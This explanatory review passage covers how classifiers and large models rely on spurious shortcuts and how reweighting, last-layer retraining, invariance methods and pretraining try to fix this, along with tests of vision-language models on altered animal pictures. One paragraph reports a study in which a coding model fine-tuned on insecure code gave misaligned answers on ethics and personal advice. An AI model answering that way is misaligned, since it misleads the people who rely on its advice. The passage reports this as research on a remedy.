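Group DRO requires someone to record the background of every training picture. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one network, collecting the training pictures it gets wrong, and then training a second network that gives those pictures more weight. The mistakes are likely to include many waterbirds on land, because networks often learn the shortcut first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that early training picks up a strong and common shortcut faster than the reliable feature.

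Just Train Twice reaches a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, not far below group DRO. But a developer must still choose how long to train the first network and how heavily to weight the examples it gets wrong, and researchers usually make these choices using a second set of images that has group labels. Newer methods also depend on such labels. *ProME* (2026) infers its own groups during training but uses the true ones to select a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select a model for every method it compares, including those that train without them.

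Small differences between the published results of different methods mean little, because even the results for ordinary training vary widely. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks the ordinary way on Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 63.7%, depending on how they tuned the network. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports 69.1% for ordinary training, with a margin of 4.7 points.

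### Retraining only the last layer

A much cheaper method leaves most of the network unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call it deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced pictures.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the features into scores for the labels.
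3. Train a new last layer on a small set of other pictures with equal numbers from every group.

The new layer is a logistic regression, like the two-feature classifier. If it were trained on equal numbers of sparrows, cows, bats and penguins, their effects on the flight weight would cancel, and the layer would classify by coat alone. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used balanced samples from the validation data, which has only 133 pictures in each of its two smallest groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

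This can work only if the network already computes features of the bird. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94%, almost as high as that of a network trained on balanced pictures. The network could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

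In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks that had learned their features by different methods. After this retraining, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% for networks first trained in the ordinary way and 90.0% for those first trained with group DRO. Group DRO's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from weighting features better in the last layer, and ordinary training had learned features that were just as useful.

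Waterbirds is an easy case for this method, however, because the networks had already learned from ImageNet before they saw any Waterbirds pictures. Izmailov and colleagues gave such a network a new last layer without training its features on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, while networks that started from random weights did poorly. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of how well a method learns features.

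*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for this kind of problem. The method appears to work mostly because the retraining pictures are balanced across groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that two of the versions that seemed to work even with unbalanced pictures balance the groups indirectly.

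### When the network never learned the feature

If a network doesn't compute anything about fur, no new last layer can make it use fur. Kirichenko and colleagues found this kind of limit with the pictures that join a digit to a car or truck. A new last layer could not recover the vehicle accurately when the digit matched the label in every training picture, but it could when the digit was wrong in just 1% of them. A few counterexamples can therefore lead a network to learn the missing feature during training, even if they don't change its answers. With easier pairs, such as a digit joined to a piece of clothing, the network learned the second feature even without counterexamples.

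In many cases, retraining the last layer only partly changes which features a classifier relies on. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures raised the share of its answers that followed shape rather than texture from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on such pictures gave 81%, so a large part of the preference for texture lies below the last layer.

Medical images can have a similar problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer changed the accuracy for each group as follows:

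| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The network missed far fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Le and colleagues then looked at what individual features responded to. Retraining could keep the features that responded only to the lesion and drop those that responded only to the patch. But other features responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch instead when there was one. The new layer kept some of these features, so the classifier could still react to patches.

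*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes part of this mixing to a step that averages each feature over the whole picture just before the last layer. Its method instead learns which parts of the picture to count, and it consistently outperformed last-layer retraining in the paper's tests. This helps if the lesion and the patch are in different places, but it may not help separate a bat's fur from its wings, since both are on the same animal.

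### Altering and choosing the training pictures

Augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, with the same labels, to make a classifier ignore whatever the alteration changes. In the two-feature example, a developer could add a copy of every sparrow and cow with the flight value reversed. The copies would have the features of penguins and bats, and the classifier would learn to use only the coat. Reversing the coat instead would give the sparrow copies the bat's features, (3, −1), with the wrong label, "bird", and the classifier would learn to use only flight.

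Izmailov and colleagues found that blanking out a random block of each Waterbirds picture lowered worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. They suggest that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which encourages the network to use the background. Blending pairs of pictures raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it from 42% to 30% on satellite images.

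Generative models allow more specific changes. *SAGE* uses them to add pictures to small groups, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses them to produce images in which a shortcut no longer predicts the label. Other recent work changes which pictures a network trains on. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how the share of each subgroup affects the result.

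The choice of pictures within each group matters, as well as the group's share of the training set. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways to select a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and random selection with more of the rare combinations gave 63.7%. With the same number from each group, choosing the most difficult pictures gave 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%. The paper's own method, which selects pictures that cover many different visual concepts, did better than all of these.

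### Rules that hold in every environment

Training data often come from several sources, such as hospitals or camera locations, which researchers call environments. A shortcut may be more reliable in some environments than in others. Suppose half the animals at each of two sites are birds, all of which fly, and the rest are mammals. At the first site 10% of the mammals are bats, and at the second 40% are. A flying animal is then a bird 91% of the time at the first site but only 71% of the time at the second, while an animal with feathers is always a bird at both. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. This condition rules out flight as a feature but allows feathers.

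*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods work in practice. Earlier studies used different networks and chose their settings differently, so it was hard to tell which improvements were real. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test with seven image collections and nine training methods. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings and trained 45,900 networks in total.

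The table gives average accuracy for three ways of choosing the settings. The third uses pictures from the hidden environment, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

| Method | Chosen on familiar environments | Chosen by leaving out one familiar environment | Chosen on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
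| Best of the nine | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more augmentation and careful tuning.

IRM did much better on one artificial collection of coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes from one environment to another. It reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose its settings using the hidden environment. When they chose the settings using familiar environments, both methods scored about 52%. IRM could find a better rule, but results on the familiar environments didn't show which settings would produce it.

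Ordinary training remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites several studies that found this, including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages for four of the collections. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training scored 59.8%, IRM 52.2% and a newer method called SAGM 61.9%. Ordinary training with a different network design also scored 61.9%, so changing the network helped as much as switching to SAGM.

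*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three collections when the researchers trained only the last layers. When they trained the whole network, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. That comparison used only ordinary photographs as the hidden environment, which left little room to improve, so the method might still help with drawings or paintings.

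Nagarajan and colleagues caution that these results don't make ordinary training reliable. On DomainBed's camera-trap pictures, classifiers trained the ordinary way were right 47% of the time at new locations, and those trained with the best alternative were right 49%.

### What someone has to know first

All of these methods need information that the original training set of sparrows, gulls, dogs and cows doesn't provide. Group DRO can't give more weight to flying mammals if there are none. Just Train Twice has no mistakes to collect, because the first classifier labels every training animal correctly. Last-layer retraining needs bats or penguins for its balanced set. IRM can't rule out flight if flight predicts the label perfectly at every site, and augmentation works only if the developer chooses to vary flight and keep the coat unchanged.

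Le and colleagues faced this problem with the skin lesions. No malignant lesion in the collection had a patch, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images to complete the balanced set. They could do this because they already suspected that the classifier relied on the patches.

Even developers who know the shortcut may have too few examples. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* points out that the few examples in a small group don't cover its variety, however heavily they are weighted, and that groups are even smaller with several shortcuts. Two labels and ten yes/no shortcuts, for example, produce 2,048 groups.

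Correcting one feature also leaves the classifier wrong on some other unfamiliar inputs. The classifier that uses only the coat gives an aeroplane a probability of 50% for each label, but it still labels a fur hat a mammal, as confidently as it does a cow.

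## Large pretrained models as classifiers

Pretraining can supply some of the information missing from the sparrow, gull, dog and cow examples. A developer first trains a network on a large and varied collection of data, then fine-tunes it by training it further on data for one task. Pictures and text from the web include many bats, so a bat is no longer a useful test for a model pretrained on them. A comparable test needs inputs or labelling rules that are rare or absent in the model's training data.

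### What the starting weights contribute

Suppose pretraining on a collection that includes bats and penguins leaves the two-feature classifier with the weights (0, 6), so that it uses only the coat. The developer then fine-tunes it on sparrows, gulls, dogs and cows. As before, gradient descent can change the weights only along the direction (3, 1), so the component along (1, −3) from pretraining remains.

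Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved this for logistic regression in general. If the fine-tuning inputs vary in only some directions and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

final weights = w\* + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs.

Here w\* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The loss in the bat example has no minimum. But if one label in a thousand is wrong, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives sparrows a 99.9% probability of being birds, and the weights stop growing there. The table shows the probability of "bird" for the bat at that point, with and without pretraining. In the last column, the fine-tuning data also include some bats, nine in ten of which are mislabelled "bird".

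| Starting weights | No bats in fine-tuning | Mostly mislabelled bats in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no pretraining | 99.6% | 90% |
| (0, 6), pretrained | 0.5% | 90% |

Pretraining corrects the error when the fine-tuning data fit more than one label for the bat, but it doesn't change the final answer when the data determine the label, even wrongly.

### Gaps and biases in real data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. Using 78 networks trained only on ImageNet, they fitted a line that predicts a network's accuracy on an unusual test from its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They then measured how far 55 pretrained networks were above that line after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The best was only 1.8 points above the line on a second set of photographs that closely resembles ImageNet, but some were far above it on sketches of the same kinds of object.

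Those two tests differ in many ways, so the researchers also built four controlled ones. Two contained nothing new, but their fine-tuning data were misleading. In one, a colour tint matched the label during fine-tuning but not in the test. In the other, some classes became more or less common between fine-tuning and the test. The remaining two tests introduced either an unfamiliar tint or upside-down pictures. Pretrained networks gained almost nothing over the line in the first two tests and a great deal in the other two. They could still be more accurate in all four, because the measure counts only the gain beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

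Pretraining can therefore help with the original bat problem. It probably helps much less with waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test, which are rare in the training set but not missing from it.

The division has exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining reduced language models' reliance on a misleading feature, apparently because pretrained models learned more from the few counterexamples in the data.

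In their last experiment, pretraining made a very small dataset sufficient. The task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the whole collection made it hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The researchers then took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with the hair colour changed, so that only hair colour predicted the label. Fine-tuning on these 64 pictures gave high accuracy and much better results on the worst-performing group, although the set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such pictures to reach similar accuracy.

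The same limit applies to language models. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can't distinguish what causes a label from what merely accompanies it. In its main example, a coding model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics or personal advice. The paper's method tries to stop the model from starting to rely on such accompanying patterns during fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

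### How much an image-text model has already seen

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It can classify a picture without fine-tuning by comparing it with a short description of each label. CLIP does far better on sketches and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. Its training pictures came from the web, which is full of both, so this result is weaker evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar styles than many researchers took it to be.

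*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether near copies of the test pictures in the training data explained CLIP's results. Similarity clearly mattered, since a CLIP model trained on a public collection of web pictures correctly labelled 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

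The researchers then removed the training pictures that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did, 8.3 million of about 201 million. When they retrained CLIP from scratch, its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. Near copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

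A year later, the same group challenged that reassuring conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that a training set from the first study still contained at least 11 million sketches, paintings and other artistic images. A sketch of a dog might be gone, but sketches of other animals remained. This time they trained a classifier to separate photographs from artistic images and used it to build a training set with practically nothing but photographs. The table compares three training sets of 57 million pictures each:

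| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million artistic images | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on artistic images when it was trained without them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Some generalisation remained, since its 17.8% accuracy was far above chance with hundreds of labels. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer artistic images in training to reach a given accuracy on that style.

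The two studies are consistent if CLIP needs to have seen a style, but not every object in that style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports part of this explanation. In its controlled experiments, models trained on several styles did better on a style they had never seen than models trained almost entirely on photographs. The variety of pretraining data therefore seems to matter as well as the quantity. But variety does not make every unfamiliar picture easy to classify, and Li and colleagues found that even a very large pretrained network missed many foreign objects.

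### Prompts that fit two rules

A large language model can learn a classification task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. When the examples fit more than one rule, in-context learning has the same problem as the two-feature classifier.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave models prompts with 16 labelled texts. In one case, every text with the label 1 was a positive film review and every text with the label 0 was a negative restaurant review. The label could therefore stand for the opinion or for the subject. The researchers then asked about positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, which serve the same purpose as bats and penguins. They scored each rule h by

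accuracy on h = share of test texts to which the model gives the same label as h.

The two rules give different labels to every test text, so a model's scores on them add up to 100%, and a model that favors neither rule scores 50% on each.

The experiments used two versions of GPT-3, one of which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Both versions had a strong bias towards classifying text by the opinion it expressed rather than by most alternatives, such as its subject, its length or whether it contained the word "food". On tasks with pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one follows from the other, the original version tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version used the meaning. Neither version showed a clear bias when classifying abusive comments.

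Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a chosen rule. The table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed the alternative rule, such as length or punctuation, averaged over all the tasks:

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy on the alternative rule |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Examples that fit only the alternative rule | 51.6% |
| An instruction that states the rule | 54.7% |
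| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |

Examples that fit only the alternative rule, the equivalent of adding labelled bats, had a large effect, but the model still followed the intended rule only about half the time. Stating the rule plainly did little better. Steering worked best when the model had no strong preference or already favoured the intended rule.

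These models are several generations old. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a related experiment on models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, which kept the test questions the same and changed only the examples in the prompt. Accuracy was higher when the examples fitted only one rule than when they fitted several, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. The accuracy of larger models therefore still depends on which examples a user chooses, and adding ambiguous examples helps less than adding informative ones.

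A model can also apply a rule from its prompt too widely. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests this with examples that follow an artificial rule and a final question that calls for the real-world answer. Its main measure is the number of real-world answers divided by the number of answers that fit either the artificial rule or the real world. A low value means the model learned the rule from the examples but not when it stops applying.

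### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. They have been trained on so many pictures of ordinary animals that researchers now test them with altered ones. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The study asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had.

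All five models correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, but their accuracy on the altered animals averaged 2.1%. Across seven kinds of picture, which also included logos, flags and game boards, accuracy averaged 17%, and the models gave the familiar but wrong answer 76% of the time.

A simple classifier trained on the features from the models' vision components counted the legs with 95% accuracy, so those features contained the information about the extra leg. The background also contributed to the errors, since removing it raised average accuracy across the seven kinds of picture from 17% to 38%. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference.

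On part of the test, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then fell as they reasoned for longer still. o3 produced no reasoning for 36% of the questions, perhaps because it treated the pictures as easy. The later models GPT-5 and Grok 4 made similar errors.

Newer models still make this error, though they made it less often on a different test. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, had the highest accuracy on altered pictures, 64.6%.

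In 77% of the wrong answers, models gave the usual number, so most of the errors were not random miscounts. Models made this mistake much more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures, but a majority answer is normally more reliable than one person's.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question had almost no effect, so the name alone did not trigger it. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A warning that some images might be altered raised it by the same amount, to 53.8%. The main tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, which could understate the models' accuracy in ordinary use, but switching it on for four models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average.

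Letting a model compare the altered image with the original is not enough either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 had both images but answered only 26.7% of the counting questions correctly, and it followed its prior expectation in 72.7% of cases. On pictures of industrial objects it answered 86.3% correctly, so the strength of the effect depends on the subject.

Models make a similar error with famous photographs. For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited such photographs so that each contradicted a known fact, for instance by replacing a public figure's face with an artificial one. When asked who was in a picture with a replaced face, Kimi K3 named the original person in 62% of its answers. When it had rejected the new face shown alone, it still judged the whole photograph authentic 64% of the time.

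Telling the models the true event and date did not help them find the relevant errors. Giving them the same information with a picture cropped to hide the familiar scene helped all 21 models in that experiment. Even when prompted to check the people, objects and period, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of 36 models, identified the altered element or the contradiction in only 55% of the edited pictures, and GPT-5.6 did so in 36%.

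Researchers disagree about how easily a user can overcome these expectations. Vo and colleagues found that including examples of altered animals in the prompt did not help, and some models gave responses that cast doubt on whether the examples were valid. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that examples can help. It also warns that models could pass some earlier tests by copying a pattern in the answers, such as reversed labels, without using the pictures.

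*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) found that a model often gives the right answer if it tries repeatedly. With eight attempts instead of one, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose by 15 to 22 points. Some of that gain could be luck, since eight guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one. A user also wouldn't know which of the eight answers to believe.

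Altered pictures are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but they can show animals that a wildlife survey would never encounter, such as a five-legged puma. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) instead uses rare but real scenes, which are closer to the bat problem. Its guidelines give the example of a black swan, which a model that ignored the picture would describe as white. Two small models with downloadable weights, InternVL3.5-2B and InternVL3.5-8B, scored 42.9% and 44.6%, though results for such small models may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

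### Noticing that something is new

Stuart Armstrong, who developed concept extrapolation, argued in August 2026 that today's models lack a general ability to notice when a situation no longer fits their concepts. A standard classifier extends the categories it learned in training to whatever it receives, and doesn't revise them unless people retrain it. Armstrong thinks language models are good at reasoning about concepts once someone has described a situation, but poor at noticing that the description has left out what matters.

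Armstrong's example comes from a story about Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes, who responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave a disguised version to Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says he is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition.

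Claude agreed with the second listener and treated the small, pale fellow as human. It recognised the similarity to the story and suggested that a plucked bird would have been a better counterexample, but it did not consider that the fellow might be one.

This was a single informal trial, with no comparison with human readers. Armstrong acknowledges that "fellow" usually means a person and that he meant the prompt to mislead. Many people would probably read the prompt as Claude did. The trial shows that a model can accept a misleading description, but not that it does so more readily than a person would.

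One commenter on the argument objected that the onlookers in the story could see the chicken, while the model was given only a few words. On this view, a model that could describe scenes well would not make the mistake, and such failures should become rarer as models' skills improve. Another commenter thought that pretrained language models do generalise worse than people, but that many critics exaggerate the difference. They considered household robots a better test than most benchmarks, because new situations keep arising in homes and developers have less training data for them.

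Armstrong agreed that training could fix the chicken example. He said that developers can usually fix any particular failure once they make it a benchmark, but that new failures then appear elsewhere. He also observed that each side can think the same record of improvement confirms its view.

The altered-animal tests are consistent with both views. In most of the model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures, which supports the view that the problem will recede. But a higher score on a published set of pictures could also come from training on similar ones. A stronger test would check whether models that had learned to count extra legs also noticed a kind of alteration that their developers had not seen.
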